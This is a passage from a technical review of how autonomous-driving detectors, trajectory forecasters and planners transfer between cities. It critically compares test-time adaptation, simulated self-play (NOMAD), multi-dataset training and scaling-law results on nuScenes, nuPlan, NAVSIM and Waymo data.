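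On three short-term transfers, MetaDAT had an average minADE of 0.301 m, compared with 0.345 m for T4P when Wang and colleagues ran it themselves. On two long-term transfers, MetaDAT averaged 0.912 m and T4P 0.985 m. In a short-term test from Lyft to nuScenes, most of the improvement came from preparing the network, which lowered the error from 0.408 to 0.355 m. The two other changes lowered it further to 0.332 m.

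These gains are about as large as the differences between T4P results from different teams. Park and colleagues report 0.357 m for T4P on the transfer from Lyft to nuScenes, while Wang and colleagues got 0.408 m. MetaDAT's initial learning rate differs tenfold between transfers, and a developer entering a new city wouldn't know which value to use. Wang and colleagues report that their method still improves accuracy when the initial rate is poorly chosen.

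Some methods learn from stored examples instead. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, describes one that stores earlier forecasts and, once their outcomes are known, uses the most similar ones as extra input for a new forecast. Ivanovic and colleagues object that this memory keeps growing, while a car's computer has fixed limits.

### Risks of learning on the road

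The tracker's mistakes end up in the training labels. If it confuses two cars that pass each other, the recorded path jumps from one lane to the next, and the model learns from a maneuver that never happened. Park and colleagues reply that T4P can use the tracker's own rules for deciding when a road user is new, and that it starts a fresh memory whenever the tracker assigns a new identity. This helps when the tracker loses a car, but not when it swaps two cars. Their tests used the datasets' prepared tracks, which are cleaner than the tracks a car produces while driving, so the effect of such errors remains untested. Fast vehicles are also more likely to leave the sensors' range within three or six seconds, too soon to provide a complete label.

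A forecaster that adapts while driving gets few updates from rare events. A car may follow traffic for hours before it meets an ambulance or a driver going the wrong way, and by then thousands of ordinary examples have shaped the model's weights. MetaDAT makes extra updates on difficult cases to give them more influence. But a faulty track also produces a large prediction error, so the extra updates could give more influence to the tracker's worst mistakes too.

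Adapting a model to one place can also make it forget what it learned in another. For example, a model that adapts during an hour of highway driving may become worse at junctions. Park and colleagues use masked reconstruction to address this, and it clearly helps on the new data. But they measured errors only on the target datasets, so their results don't show how much the model forgets about its source city. PerReg+, from the 2025 work on adaptive prompting, trains a small set of added inputs and keeps the main network frozen, so a developer could restore the original model by removing those inputs.

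Updates also take time. *Tempora* (2026) criticizes the usual tests of test-time adaptation for assuming unlimited time. In its own tests, inputs that arrive while the model is still adapting go to a fallback model. In a T4P experiment, ten inputs arrived per second and MEK processed 3.3, so under *Tempora*'s rule two or three would go to the fallback model for each one MEK handled. T4P kept up with the data on a powerful graphics card, and updating less often made it faster but less accurate.

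The hardest problem with adapting forecasters while driving is validation. Developers normally test a fixed set of weights before release, but two cars that start the day with identical software would have different weights by the evening. Adapting quickly or lowering the average error does not solve this. Limiting updates to the last layer makes the changes easier to bound, and Ivanovic and colleagues found that their model's probabilities stayed reliable as it learned, while a fine-tuned model's became less reliable.

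A city's road layout and driving side don't change during a drive, so the forecaster doesn't have to learn them while driving. The fleet could record its first weeks in the city, and the developer could retrain the forecaster on those tracks and test it before release. Retraining would use the same labels as updating on the road, but would leave time to remove tracking errors and check for lost skills. The forecaster would then need on-road updates mainly for what earlier recordings can't contain, such as how the particular driver ahead behaves.

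## Driving planners moved from one city to another

A detection or forecasting error affects driving only if it changes the car's path. A planner may steer around a parked car in the same way even if the detector underestimates that car's length by half a meter, but it may drive straight on if the detector misses a cyclist ahead. Testing a planner together with its own perception and prediction measures the combined effect of such errors.

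Small detection errors seem to affect planning only slightly. Karnchanachari and colleagues added random errors to the position and size of each object in the clean nuPlan tracks, scaled to the difference between a live detector and their offline one. The driving score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 out of 1. The test included no missed objects, and a detector in an unfamiliar city would probably make larger errors.

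### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

Open-loop testing compares planned paths with a recorded human drive. For these tests, nuScenes studies usually report the average distance between the planned and recorded positions over the next three seconds. They also report a collision rate, which is roughly the share of planned positions that overlap another road user's recorded position. nuPlan's open-loop score runs from 0 to 1 and combines errors in position and heading.

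In closed-loop testing, where the planner steers a simulated car, nuPlan scores each scenario as

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress and driving in an oncoming lane. The scores $s_j$ cover safe time gaps (weight $w_j = 5$), progress along the route (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). Suppose a planner covers 80% of the route and strays into an oncoming lane, which gives it a multiplier of 0.5, but is otherwise perfect. Its weighted average is 15/16, or 0.94, and the multiplier reduces its final score to 0.47.

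nuPlan has two closed-loop modes. In the non-reactive mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive mode, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they can brake for the planner's car, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording.

A planner can score well in open loop and still drive badly, because each open-loop plan starts from a position that a human driver reached. In closed loop, a small steering error puts the car somewhere the human never was, and the next plan starts from there.

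Open-loop errors can also be low without any perception. AD-MLP receives the car's own motion but no camera images. On nuScenes, *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.66 m for AD-MLP and 0.65 m for SparseDrive, which uses cameras. The gap is larger on turns, where AD-MLP's error is 1.13 m and SparseDrive's is 0.85 m. A low average error in a new city may therefore mean only that most of the test drives were easy to predict from the car's own motion.

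### A planner trained only in Las Vegas

Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas recordings and tested it in all four nuPlan cities. The planner takes tracks and a lane map as input instead of camera images.

| Test city | Open loop | Closed loop, non-reactive | Closed loop, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Boston | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
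| Singapore | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The average score over the three unseen cities was 53.8% lower than in Las Vegas in open loop, 35.1% lower in the non-reactive mode and 41.5% lower in the reactive mode. The experiment has no planner trained in Boston, Pittsburgh or Singapore, so these drops don't measure transfer gaps and may partly reflect differences in difficulty between the cities. Difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the open-loop drop, though, because UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open loop in the study's main comparison, where it presumably trained on all four cities.

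Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the low scores in Singapore to left-hand traffic. The closed-loop score directly penalizes driving in an oncoming lane, so a planner that keeps to the right in Singapore would score much lower. But Pittsburgh has right-hand traffic, as Boston does, and UrbanDriver's reactive score was still 0.18 lower in Pittsburgh than in Boston. Pittsburgh's own customs about who goes first when cars turn left may be one reason.

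The study describes the agreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores as relatively weak, although the four cities rank in the same order on all three scores. The size of the drop differs. UrbanDriver's open-loop score was 37% lower in Boston than in Las Vegas, while its closed-loop scores were only 12% to 14% lower.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree much more clearly when comparing planners. A rule-based planner that follows the lane center and keeps its distance from the car ahead scored 0.30 in open loop, far below UrbanDriver's 0.90. In the two closed-loop modes it scored 0.73 and 0.76, ahead of UrbanDriver's 0.68 and 0.67. The reactive mode may favor the rule-based planner because the simulated traffic uses a similar driving model, but the rule-based planner also scored higher in the non-reactive mode. A developer choosing by open-loop score would therefore have picked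 the planner that drove worse in closed loop.

### Camera-based planners in Boston and Singapore

Most other cross-city tests are open-loop and use nuScenes with camera-based planners such as UniAD, VAD and SparseDrive, which detect, forecast and plan in one network. The table shows path errors and collision rates before and after each remedy. The RoCA results use unlabeled target data, and P²-TTA is the method from *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*.

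| Remedy | Planner | Trained in | Tested in | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCA | VAD-T | Boston | Singapore | 1.245 → 1.025 | 0.430 → 0.192 |
| RoCA | SparseDrive | Boston | Singapore | 0.904 → 0.711 | 0.174 → 0.132 |
| RoCA | VAD-T | Singapore | Boston | 1.157 → 0.951 | 0.224 → 0.172 |
| RoCA | SparseDrive | Singapore | Boston | 1.014 → 0.688 | 0.241 → 0.115 |
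| ExpertAD | UniAD | Boston | Singapore | 1.26 → 1.24 | 0.29 → 0.24 |
| ExpertAD | UniAD | Singapore | Boston | 1.24 → 1.08 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| CityGen | UniAD | Singapore | Boston | 1.045 → 0.984 | 0.442 → 0.350 |
| P²-TTA | SparseDrive | Boston | One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
| P²-TTA | SparseDrive | Boston | Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| P²-TTA | SparseDrive | Boston | Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 | 0.51 → 0.47 |

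Small changes in the collision rate are weak evidence. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 samples across both cities, so SparseDrive's drop from 0.174% to 0.132% corresponds to at most two or three samples.

#### RoCA

RoCA keeps a library of typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. It sorts the paths into groups, such as different kinds of left turn, and finds the group that best fits the current scene. Within that group, a Gaussian process, a statistical method for interpolating between examples, predicts the path as

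$$\hat p = \bar w + \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}\,(W-\bar w)$$

where $e$ is the network's description of the current scene, $B$ the stored descriptions, $W$ their paths, $\bar w$ the average path and $\kappa$ a measure of similarity. The process also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high when the scene resembles nothing in the library.

During training in the source city, the ordinary planner learns to match these predictions as well as the human drivers. In the target city, the predictions serve as pseudo-labels. With SparseDrive, source training alone lowered the error by about 12% in each direction, compared with 3% on the standard nuScenes test, which covers both cities. This suggests a benefit specific to new places, but with VAD-T the error fell more on the standard test (16%) than in Singapore (5%) or Boston (13%).

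Yasarla and colleagues also fine-tuned SparseDrive on labeled target data, which lowered its error to 0.544 m in Singapore and 0.671 m in Boston. RoCA's adaptation without labels closes 54% of the gap to these errors in Singapore and 95% in Boston. The fine-tuned planner was trained on data from both cities, so it isn't a true in-city reference.

The uncertainty estimates can also be used to choose which recordings to label. When RoCA adapted SparseDrive with the most uncertain 5% of the Singapore training data, the error fell to 0.673 m, compared with 0.707 m for a random 5%.

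#### ExpertAD

ExpertAD changes the planner's design and does not adapt the planner in the new city. It adds a component that strengthens the image features most useful for tracking or mapping. It also replaces the prediction stage with eight small networks that specialize in inputs such as the map, the car's speed or the navigation command. A router chooses four of them for each scene, so irrelevant tasks interfere less with the plan.

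The results in *ExpertAD* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggest that its design makes planners more accurate but no better at transferring to a new city. On the standard nuScenes test, the design lowered UniAD's error by 14%, from 1.03 to 0.89 m. It lowered the error by 13% when UniAD moved from Singapore to Boston, but by only 2% from Boston to Singapore. It lowered VAD's error by 9% on the standard test and by 2% to 4% in a new city.

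#### CityGen

*CityGen* creates training images that combine Singapore's street layouts with Boston's appearance. It projects the lane lines and the boxes around road users from a Singapore recording into each camera view. An image generator then fills in the rest, using a vision-language model's descriptions of unlabeled Boston video. Since the roads and vehicles stay in place, the Singapore labels remain valid. The planner trains on these images, then on real Singapore images.

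The Boston descriptions matter, because when the generator used Singapore descriptions instead, UniAD's path error in Boston was 1.169 m, worse than the 1.045 m without generated images. However, changing the appearance can't teach the planner Boston's road shapes or driving side, because every layout still comes from Singapore.

The two open-loop measures sometimes rank image generators differently. Panacea, an earlier generator, gave a path error of 0.982 m, slightly lower than CityGen's 0.984 m, but its collision rate of 0.555% was the highest in the comparison.

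#### P²-TTA

P²-TTA makes a small change to the planner's weights after each camera frame while the planner runs. The change should make the perception outputs more confident and reduce the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions. The method keeps the weights within a narrow range around a running average of earlier weights, and accepts a change only if the earlier plan, recomputed with the new weights, comes closer to the car's actual position. In SparseDrive, it adjusts only 7,680 of 86 million parameters, which takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

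P²-TTA reduced path errors by 15% in One-North, 9% in Queenstown and 5% in Holland Village. The study reports that the method recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy, but it measures the loss against SparseDrive's score in Boston, so these percentages are not shares of a transfer gap. On ordinary nuScenes data, the method lowered path errors by an average of only 1.9% across five planners, so the larger gains in Singapore probably reflect adaptation to an unfamiliar place.

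The open-loop test may make P²-TTA look more useful than it would be on the road. In nuScenes, a human drove the car, so its actual position shows the planner what a Singapore driver did. If the planner were steering, the car would mostly go where the planner sent it, and the planner would learn much less from comparing its plan with the car's position. The method improved the closed-loop scores of five planners on ten simulated routes, but that test added noise to the camera images and didn't involve a new city.

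### Why results for the same planner differ

Yasarla and colleagues report an error of 0.904 m in Singapore for SparseDrive trained in Boston, while the P²-TTA study reports 1.06 to 1.32 m across three Singapore districts. Dividing Singapore into districts doesn't explain the difference, since all three district errors are above 0.904 m. The P²-TTA study trained its own SparseDrive, so its training schedule may have produced a weaker planner. The studies may also have used different test scenes.

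Scoring rules can cause differences just as large. The P²-TTA study gives SparseDrive's error on undisturbed nuScenes images as 1.13 m in one table and about 0.6 m in others. The higher figure counts only the position errors at the end of each one-, two- and three-second forecast. If an error grows steadily to 2 m after three seconds, the average along the whole path is about 1 m. The Boston error of 0.61 m suggests that the city test used the more lenient rule, so scoring probably doesn't explain the higher errors in Singapore.

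UniAD's error also varies between studies. When the model is trained in Singapore and tested in Boston without any remedy, its error is 1.24 m in Jiang and colleagues' tests and 1.045 m in CityGen's. This difference of about 0.2 m is larger than the gain from either remedy, so the remedies can't be ranked by comparing results across studies.

CityGen's reference model may have been trained on its own test scenes, since it was trained on "the full nuScenes dataset" and the benchmark tests on "all Boston scenes". The paper also calls the Boston test set "held-out", which would mean that only the validation scenes from Boston were used for testing. Even then, most of the test streets would also appear in the training data, as in other work on the standard nuScenes split.

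Either kind of overlap would make the reference too good and the share of the gap that CityGen closes too small. CityGen reportedly closes 35% of the gap in path error and 23% of the gap in segmentation. The segmentation reference scores 76.0, against 43.5 for the model trained only in Singapore, and memorization of Boston's streets could explain a gap that large.

### NOMAD: practicing on the target city's map

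The nuScenes remedies mostly adjust how a planner interprets images. Wang and colleagues instead let a driving policy practice on the target city's roads in simulation. Their method, NOMAD, needs a lane map and rough figures for traffic density and speed, but no recordings of local drivers to imitate. A move from Boston to Singapore works as follows:

1. Train a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios. Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses a small change in the car's position and heading.
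2. Generate traffic on 3,200 sections of the Singapore map. Software places vehicles on the lanes and gives each one a speed and a destination farther along the road. Eight versions of each section give 25,600 scenarios.
3. Let copies of the Boston policy drive all the vehicles at once, which is called self-play. A vehicle receives 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to higher rewards more likely.
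4. Penalize the policy for moving away from the one that imitated Boston drivers.

Without the last step, the policy could learn to reach its destinations with abrupt movements that no human would make. If $\pi_0$ is the imitated policy and $\pi$ the new one, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) - 0.08\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is averaged over the situations that the vehicles meet. It is largest when the new policy abandons something human drivers often do. Suppose Boston drivers brake half the time in some situation and coast the other half. If the new policy brakes only 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. If it brakes 1% of the time, the divergence is 1.61.

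The next table shows the results on 800 recorded nine-second scenarios from Singapore. Success means coming within 2 m of the destination in time. Realism measures how closely the policy's speeds, distances and lane-keeping match those of the recorded drivers.

| Policy | Success (%) | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.3 | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.5 | 0.701 |
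| NOMAD, most realistic version | 87.3 | 0.770 |
| NOMAD, most successful version | 94.3 | 0.757 |
| Replayed human drives | 88.3 | 0.806 |

The replayed human drives sometimes miss their destinations because the simulator rounds each movement to one of the policy's fixed steps. Without this rounding, they all succeed, so NOMAD's higher success rate doesn't mean that it drives better than people.

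Most of the improvement came from vehicles staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% of cases to 0.9%, and failures from running out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. In the move from Singapore to Boston, the overall failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

### How much of NOMAD's gain comes from adapting to the city

The rise from 42% to as much as 94% is much larger than the 13.2-point transfer gap between the two imitation policies. By the usual formula, NOMAD closes 340% to 390% of that gap, mostly by correcting failures caused by weak imitation rather than the change of city.

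A fairer comparison for NOMAD is a stronger local policy, which Wang and colleagues trained to imitate Singapore drivers and then let practice in Singapore, using both recorded and generated scenarios. It did only modestly better than NOMAD, so recordings of local drivers seem to add little to these two scores once a policy can practice on the local map.

To test whether the map matters, Wang and colleagues also let the Boston policy practice in Boston before testing it in Singapore. It did better than imitation alone, but its success rate leveled off well below NOMAD's. This gap is the best evidence that part of NOMAD's gain is specific to the city. However, the Boston practice used recorded scenarios while NOMAD used a larger set of generated ones, which may explain some of the gap. Practice on generated Boston traffic would isolate the effect of the map.

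The generated traffic was unrealistic. Neighboring vehicles were typically 124 m apart, compared with 27 m in the recordings, and nearly all the vehicles were moving, compared with about half. A classifier could distinguish generated scenes from recorded ones almost perfectly. Moderate errors in the assumed traffic density made little difference, although large errors lowered the success rate. NOMAD therefore seems to learn mainly from the shape of the roads.

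Driving side seems to have a smaller effect on average, as the mirrored scenarios suggested, but it matters in individual cases. In the Boston scenario where the unadapted Singapore policy caused a head-on collision, the version adapted with NOMAD kept all four vehicles on the right, and they all reached their destinations.

A policy trained in Singapore only by self-play, with no imitation, reached almost every destination but drove less realistically, so imitation mainly makes the driving more human-like. NOMAD also loses some of this realism during self-play. Its score for realistic speed and acceleration fell from about 0.51 to 0.42.

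The success rate is a lenient measure of safe driving. The simulation continues after a collision, so a vehicle can hit another and still count as successful if it reaches its destination. In the main test, the same policy drives every moving vehicle, so the vehicles may cooperate in ways that human drivers wouldn't. Traffic is also light, with a median of three vehicles at the start of a scene.

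In Singapore, NOMAD's training and test scenarios use the same roads in One-North. This is reasonable for a method that assumes a map of the area where the car will drive, but it doesn't test the planner in districts outside that map. Wang and colleagues also note that the map omits some features, such as parking areas, so some situations are missing from training.

NOMAD receives the exact positions of nearby vehicles and road edges, so its results exclude errors that cameras or a detector would make in Singapore. The simulator also moves vehicles directly to their next position without modeling tires or steering. Wang and colleagues describe NOMAD as an efficient way to adapt a policy, not as proof that the policy is ready for the road.

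Local driving customs are harder for NOMAD to learn because a lane map doesn't contain them. The reward depends only on whether the car reaches its destination, collides or leaves the road, and the penalty keeps the policy close to how Boston drivers drive. If Singapore drivers leave larger gaps when merging, for example, NOMAD would learn to do the same only if smaller gaps caused collisions in the simulation.

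## Training on many cities and datasets

Adapting a planner to each new city takes fresh work every time. A developer could instead train one model on so many places that a new city usually resembles something in the training data. Suppose that one city in five has a certain type of junction. If the training data comes from $n$ cities chosen at random, the chance that it includes such a junction is

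$$1-(1-0.2)^n$$

or 20% for one city, 67% for five and 89% for ten. More hours of driving in a city without such junctions don't change the chance. The cities also have to differ in the way that matters, since ten American cities would still contain no left-hand traffic.

The argument for training on many cities and datasets combines three claims that need different tests. Researchers can test whether more data helps by adding recordings. To test whether variety helps, they need to compare equally large training sets from different numbers of places. To test whether the benefit extends to a new city, they need to evaluate the model in a city that supplied no training data. One claim can hold without the others. In online mapping, for example, extra frames from the same nuScenes streets helped a lot on those streets but hardly at all on new ones.

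### Combined training in UniTraj

Feng and colleagues pooled the training data of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo, about two million vehicle paths, and trained their three forecasters on the pool. The table gives each forecaster's error (brier-minFDE) on a test dataset after training on that dataset's own training data and after training on the pool.

| Tested on | MTR | Wayformer | AutoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
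| nuScenes | 2.86 → 2.27 | 3.06 → 2.32 | 3.36 → 3.07 |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.08 → 1.99 | 2.38 → 2.12 | 2.51 → 2.54 |
| Waymo | 2.13 → 2.13 | 2.10 → 2.09 | 2.47 → 2.47 |

Forecasters improved more when pooling added more data to their training sets. nuScenes makes up only 1.6% of the pool, so pooling gave its forecasters 63 times as many training paths as the 32,000 they had before. Waymo makes up 89%, so its forecasters gained only 12% more data and hardly improved.

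AutoBot benefited least, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its small size. But Wayformer gained more than the much larger MTR, so size isn't the only factor.

On nuScenes, pooling mostly helped MTR with turns. Its error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 4.82 to 3.53 on right turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight paths. For stationary cars it rose slightly, from 2.15 to 2.23. The hardest cases, where a simple extrapolation of the past path misses by 50 to 100 m, barely improved (4.25 to 4.20).

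### Variety at equal size

Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 random samples from each dataset to separate the effect of data variety from that of data volume. The model in the last row of the table used all three sets of samples, so it had three times as much training data as the others.

| Trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
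| Argoverse 2 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

On both nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the model trained on Waymo data does better than the other model trained on an outside dataset. The amount of training data can't explain this, so the result supports the view that variety helps, although the lead on nuScenes is only 0.25. Waymo's data is varied mainly in its maneuvers, with more turns and fewer easily predicted paths. Argoverse 2 already covers six cities, so the test provides little evidence about whether adding cities helps.

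AutoBot transferred better after training on the full Waymo dataset than after training on 30,000 samples from it, so volume may matter too. However, the full dataset also contains more streets and rare maneuvers, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of variety.

More data doesn't always improve transfer, as Yao and colleagues found with models trained on the larger Waymo dataset. They also tried training on every road user in a scene instead of one. This reduced the increase in minADE from 0.31 m to 0.25 m when their small polynomial model moved from Waymo to Argoverse 2. For the much larger QCNet, the increase stayed at 0.35 m, possibly because it trained on simplified scenes.

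UniTraj's pool includes the training portion of every test dataset, so its gains don't show that combined training helps in an unseen city. On nuScenes, MTR had an error of 3.10 after training on Waymo alone and 3.72 after training on Argoverse 2 alone, but 2.27 after training on the full pool. Much of that improvement probably came from the 32,000 nuScenes paths in the pool. Training on only Waymo and Argoverse 2 combined would show how much.

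*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (Jaiswal, 2026) has the same problem. It compared models trained on 63,000 scenarios from nuPlan alone with models trained on 63,000 from a mixture of nuPlan and Argoverse 2, and tested both on Argoverse 2. The mixture lowered the average "surprise" from 0.273 to 0.228. But it was a random sample from a pool of about 63,000 nuPlan and 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios, so roughly three quarters of it came from the test dataset.

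Surprise measures how well a model predicts its own internal description of the next two seconds, not its accuracy, and these descriptions may differ between models even for the same scene. A model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios had a surprise of 0.264, higher than the mixture's, which Jaiswal takes as evidence that diversity matters more than volume. But that model's training became unstable, and Jaiswal ran it only once.

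### Leaving one city out

In a leave-one-city-out test, researchers train a model on every city in a dataset except one, test it in that city, and repeat the procedure for each city in turn. Comparing the result with a model trained on all the cities shows what the local data contributed:

$$\text{loss in city } c = \text{score}_c(\text{all cities}) - \text{score}_c(\text{all cities except } c)$$

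This still doesn't show whether the variety of cities helped. To find out, researchers could train one model on 40,000 samples from one city and another on 10,000 from each of four cities, then test both in a fifth. nuScenes can't support this comparison because it covers only two cities.

#### Pittsburgh left out

Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from NAVSIM's training data, which cut only 9% of the scenes. The next table gives the scores in Pittsburgh after training with and without the local data. The right-hand column uses recorded scenes from NAVSIM's harder second version, which has a different scoring formula.

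| Planner | NAVSIM | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 → 75.0 | 68.3 → 48.9 |
| Latent TransFuser | 79.4 → 68.8 | 62.3 → 46.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 55.4 → 52.1 | 38.1 → 35.2 |

Training on over 77,000 scenes from Boston, Las Vegas and Singapore didn't make up for the missing Pittsburgh data. Three cities may be too few, and most of the scenes came from Las Vegas.

The loss may come more from testing on unfamiliar streets than from leaving out Pittsburgh as a city. Poh and colleagues also ran a street-level split, which withheld the test streets but kept other Pittsburgh streets in training. Even so, at places in Pittsburgh that the original training drives had passed, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points and Latent TransFuser lost 7.7. The two experiments use different test scenes, so subtracting one loss from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the city. A fair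 leave-one-city-out test would compare against a model trained on other streets in the same city.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), who found no drop for DrivoR without Pittsburgh, ran a different test of memory in *Driving on Memory*. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored image features from earlier drives within 20 m of the car. These features contain the road layout but not the current traffic. DrivoR scored 93.7 on NAVSIM with its cameras, 91.1 with the stored features and 72.9 with neither.

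This result suggests that a planner can score well on NAVSIM while reacting little to other drivers. Leaving a city out of NAVSIM may therefore test a planner on unfamiliar roads much more than on unfamiliar driving habits. The result doesn't show that ordinary planners rely on memory, because a planner with working cameras can get most of the road layout from them, even in a new city.

#### All four nuPlan cities

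*To Route or to Adapt?* left out each nuPlan city in turn while fine-tuning an existing planner. The table shows the planned path's largest sideways distance, in meters, from the line of the lane where the car started. The last column averages the three runs that included the city.

| Test city | Before fine-tuning | City left out | City included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.17 | 1.63 | 1.71 |
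| Pittsburgh | 4.51 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| Las Vegas | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Singapore | 8.64 | 5.60 | 5.38 |

Leaving a city out made almost no difference. But the original planner had already trained on nuPlan, probably including all four cities, so none of them was unseen.

Sideways distance is also a poor guide to driving quality, because a correct turn takes the car far from the line of its starting lane. In closed-loop tests, the fine-tuned planners scored lower than the original in every left-out city, despite their smaller sideways distances. In Singapore the score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and the planner left the drivable area much more often.

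#### Many cities, but none unseen

Other multi-city studies test models in the cities they were trained on. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023) trained one driving policy on 11 cities from three datasets and measured its error across the same 11. The policy also takes the city as an input.

*Learning and Aggregating Lane Graphs for Urban Automated Driving* (2023) compared models that predict lane networks in four cities. The model trained on all four cities performed best on average, and models trained on a single city were not always the best in that city. Training on pooled data can therefore work better than training on local data alone, at least when the pool includes the local data. The single-city models also worked reasonably well in the other cities.

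### Lidar detectors trained on several datasets

Joint training is harder for lidar detectors than for forecasters because the labels disagree. Before pooling datasets, developers must reconcile several things:

- **Point ranges.** If a detector receives KITTI's points from behind the car, where nothing has labels, training treats the vehicles there as background. The same happens when one dataset labels cars out to a greater distance than another. Developers can crop the scans or ignore the unlabeled areas.
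- **Box conventions.** If the same points need a 1.8 m box under one set of rules and a 2.0 m box under another, a shared detector will tend to predict something in between, which is wrong for both.
- **Class lists.** Merging KITTI's vehicle classes to match Waymo's single one discards detail, and keeping them separate leaves the Waymo labels ambiguous.
- **Amounts of data.** If every labeled car in KITTI and Waymo has the same chance of selection, only 3 in 1,000 come from KITTI.

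Uni3D, a detector design from 2023, normalizes each dataset with its own statistics and gives each its own output layers. Its developers found that simply merging datasets could leave a detector less accurate than training it on one dataset. Separate output layers let the detector follow each dataset's labeling rules, but data from a new city belongs to none of the training datasets, so a developer would still have to choose which layers to use there.

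*MDT3D* comes closer to testing on an unseen city because it evaluates detectors on datasets absent from training. For training, it replaces the datasets' different class lists with a few broad classes and pastes objects from one dataset into scans from another. This improved results for several detectors. The test datasets differed from the training data in lidar as well as location, so some of the improvement may come from training on a variety of sensors.

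MS3D, also from 2023, combines detectors trained separately on different source datasets. It runs them on unlabeled target scans, merges their boxes and uses the results as pseudo-labels. Each detector can keep its own labeling conventions, and the merged boxes can be better than those of any one detector. Because the method needs recordings from the target city, it is a form of unsupervised domain adaptation rather than a test of training on many places.

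Pooling data is simpler when one company recorded all of it with the same sensors and labeling rules. In Waymo's data, for example, adding San Francisco scenes to the training set improved pedestrian detection in suburban scenes.

### When added data hurts

Negative transfer occurs when adding data from one place lowers accuracy in another, which can happen even with identical sensors. When Caine and colleagues added pseudo-labeled San Francisco recordings, their model's vehicle score in Kirkland rose but its pedestrian score fell. A developer who checked only the average over classes could miss the drop in pedestrian accuracy.

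The order of training also matters. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 Waymo samples and then fine-tuned it on Argoverse 2. Fine-tuning improved its brier-minFDE by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but worsened it by 0.52 on Waymo. In the opposite order, brier-minFDE improved by 2.06 on Waymo and worsened by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. Training on all the datasets at once avoided this drop in accuracy on the first dataset, and in the equal-size test it lowered the error on all three.

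A developer who has already trained a model can get some of the same protection by mixing old data into the new. *To Route or to Adapt?* fine-tuned a planner on 20 scenes from a new district in Japan. When nothing was done to preserve its earlier performance, the planner's sideways distances in its four original areas grew by a combined 17 to 38 m. Adding 200 scenes from those areas limited the increase to about 1 m.

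### How error falls with more driving data

The most relevant scaling study tests on places absent from training. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based planner on 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings from more than ten countries. They kept all drives that shared a location, directly or through other drives, on the same side of the split. The final error of the planned three-second path, relative to its value with 16 hours of data, closely followed

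$$0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours this gives 0.58, so the error had fallen by about 42%. Unlimited data would lower it by only about another 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, and a 5% improvement 273,000.

Those estimates are probably too low. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. But a larger image network reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so the limit of 0.543 is partly due to the small model's size.

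The study supports the claim that more data helps in new places, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the number of hours and the number of places grew together. The test regions were new, but Naumann and colleagues gave the training and test sets a similar mix of road types, weather and light, so a city with unusual roads might benefit less. For such a city, the kind of data may matter more than the number of hours. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier scaling study in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

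Waymo's largest published study has far more data but no reported test in an unseen city. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving from cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They trained 84 models with up to 118 million parameters. With $C$ for the amount of computation used in training, the prediction loss followed

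$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computation doesn't remove. For the best results, ten times as much computation should go into a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many training examples. Baniodeh and colleagues list the geographic mix of the data among the possible reasons for the floor, but leave the question to later work.

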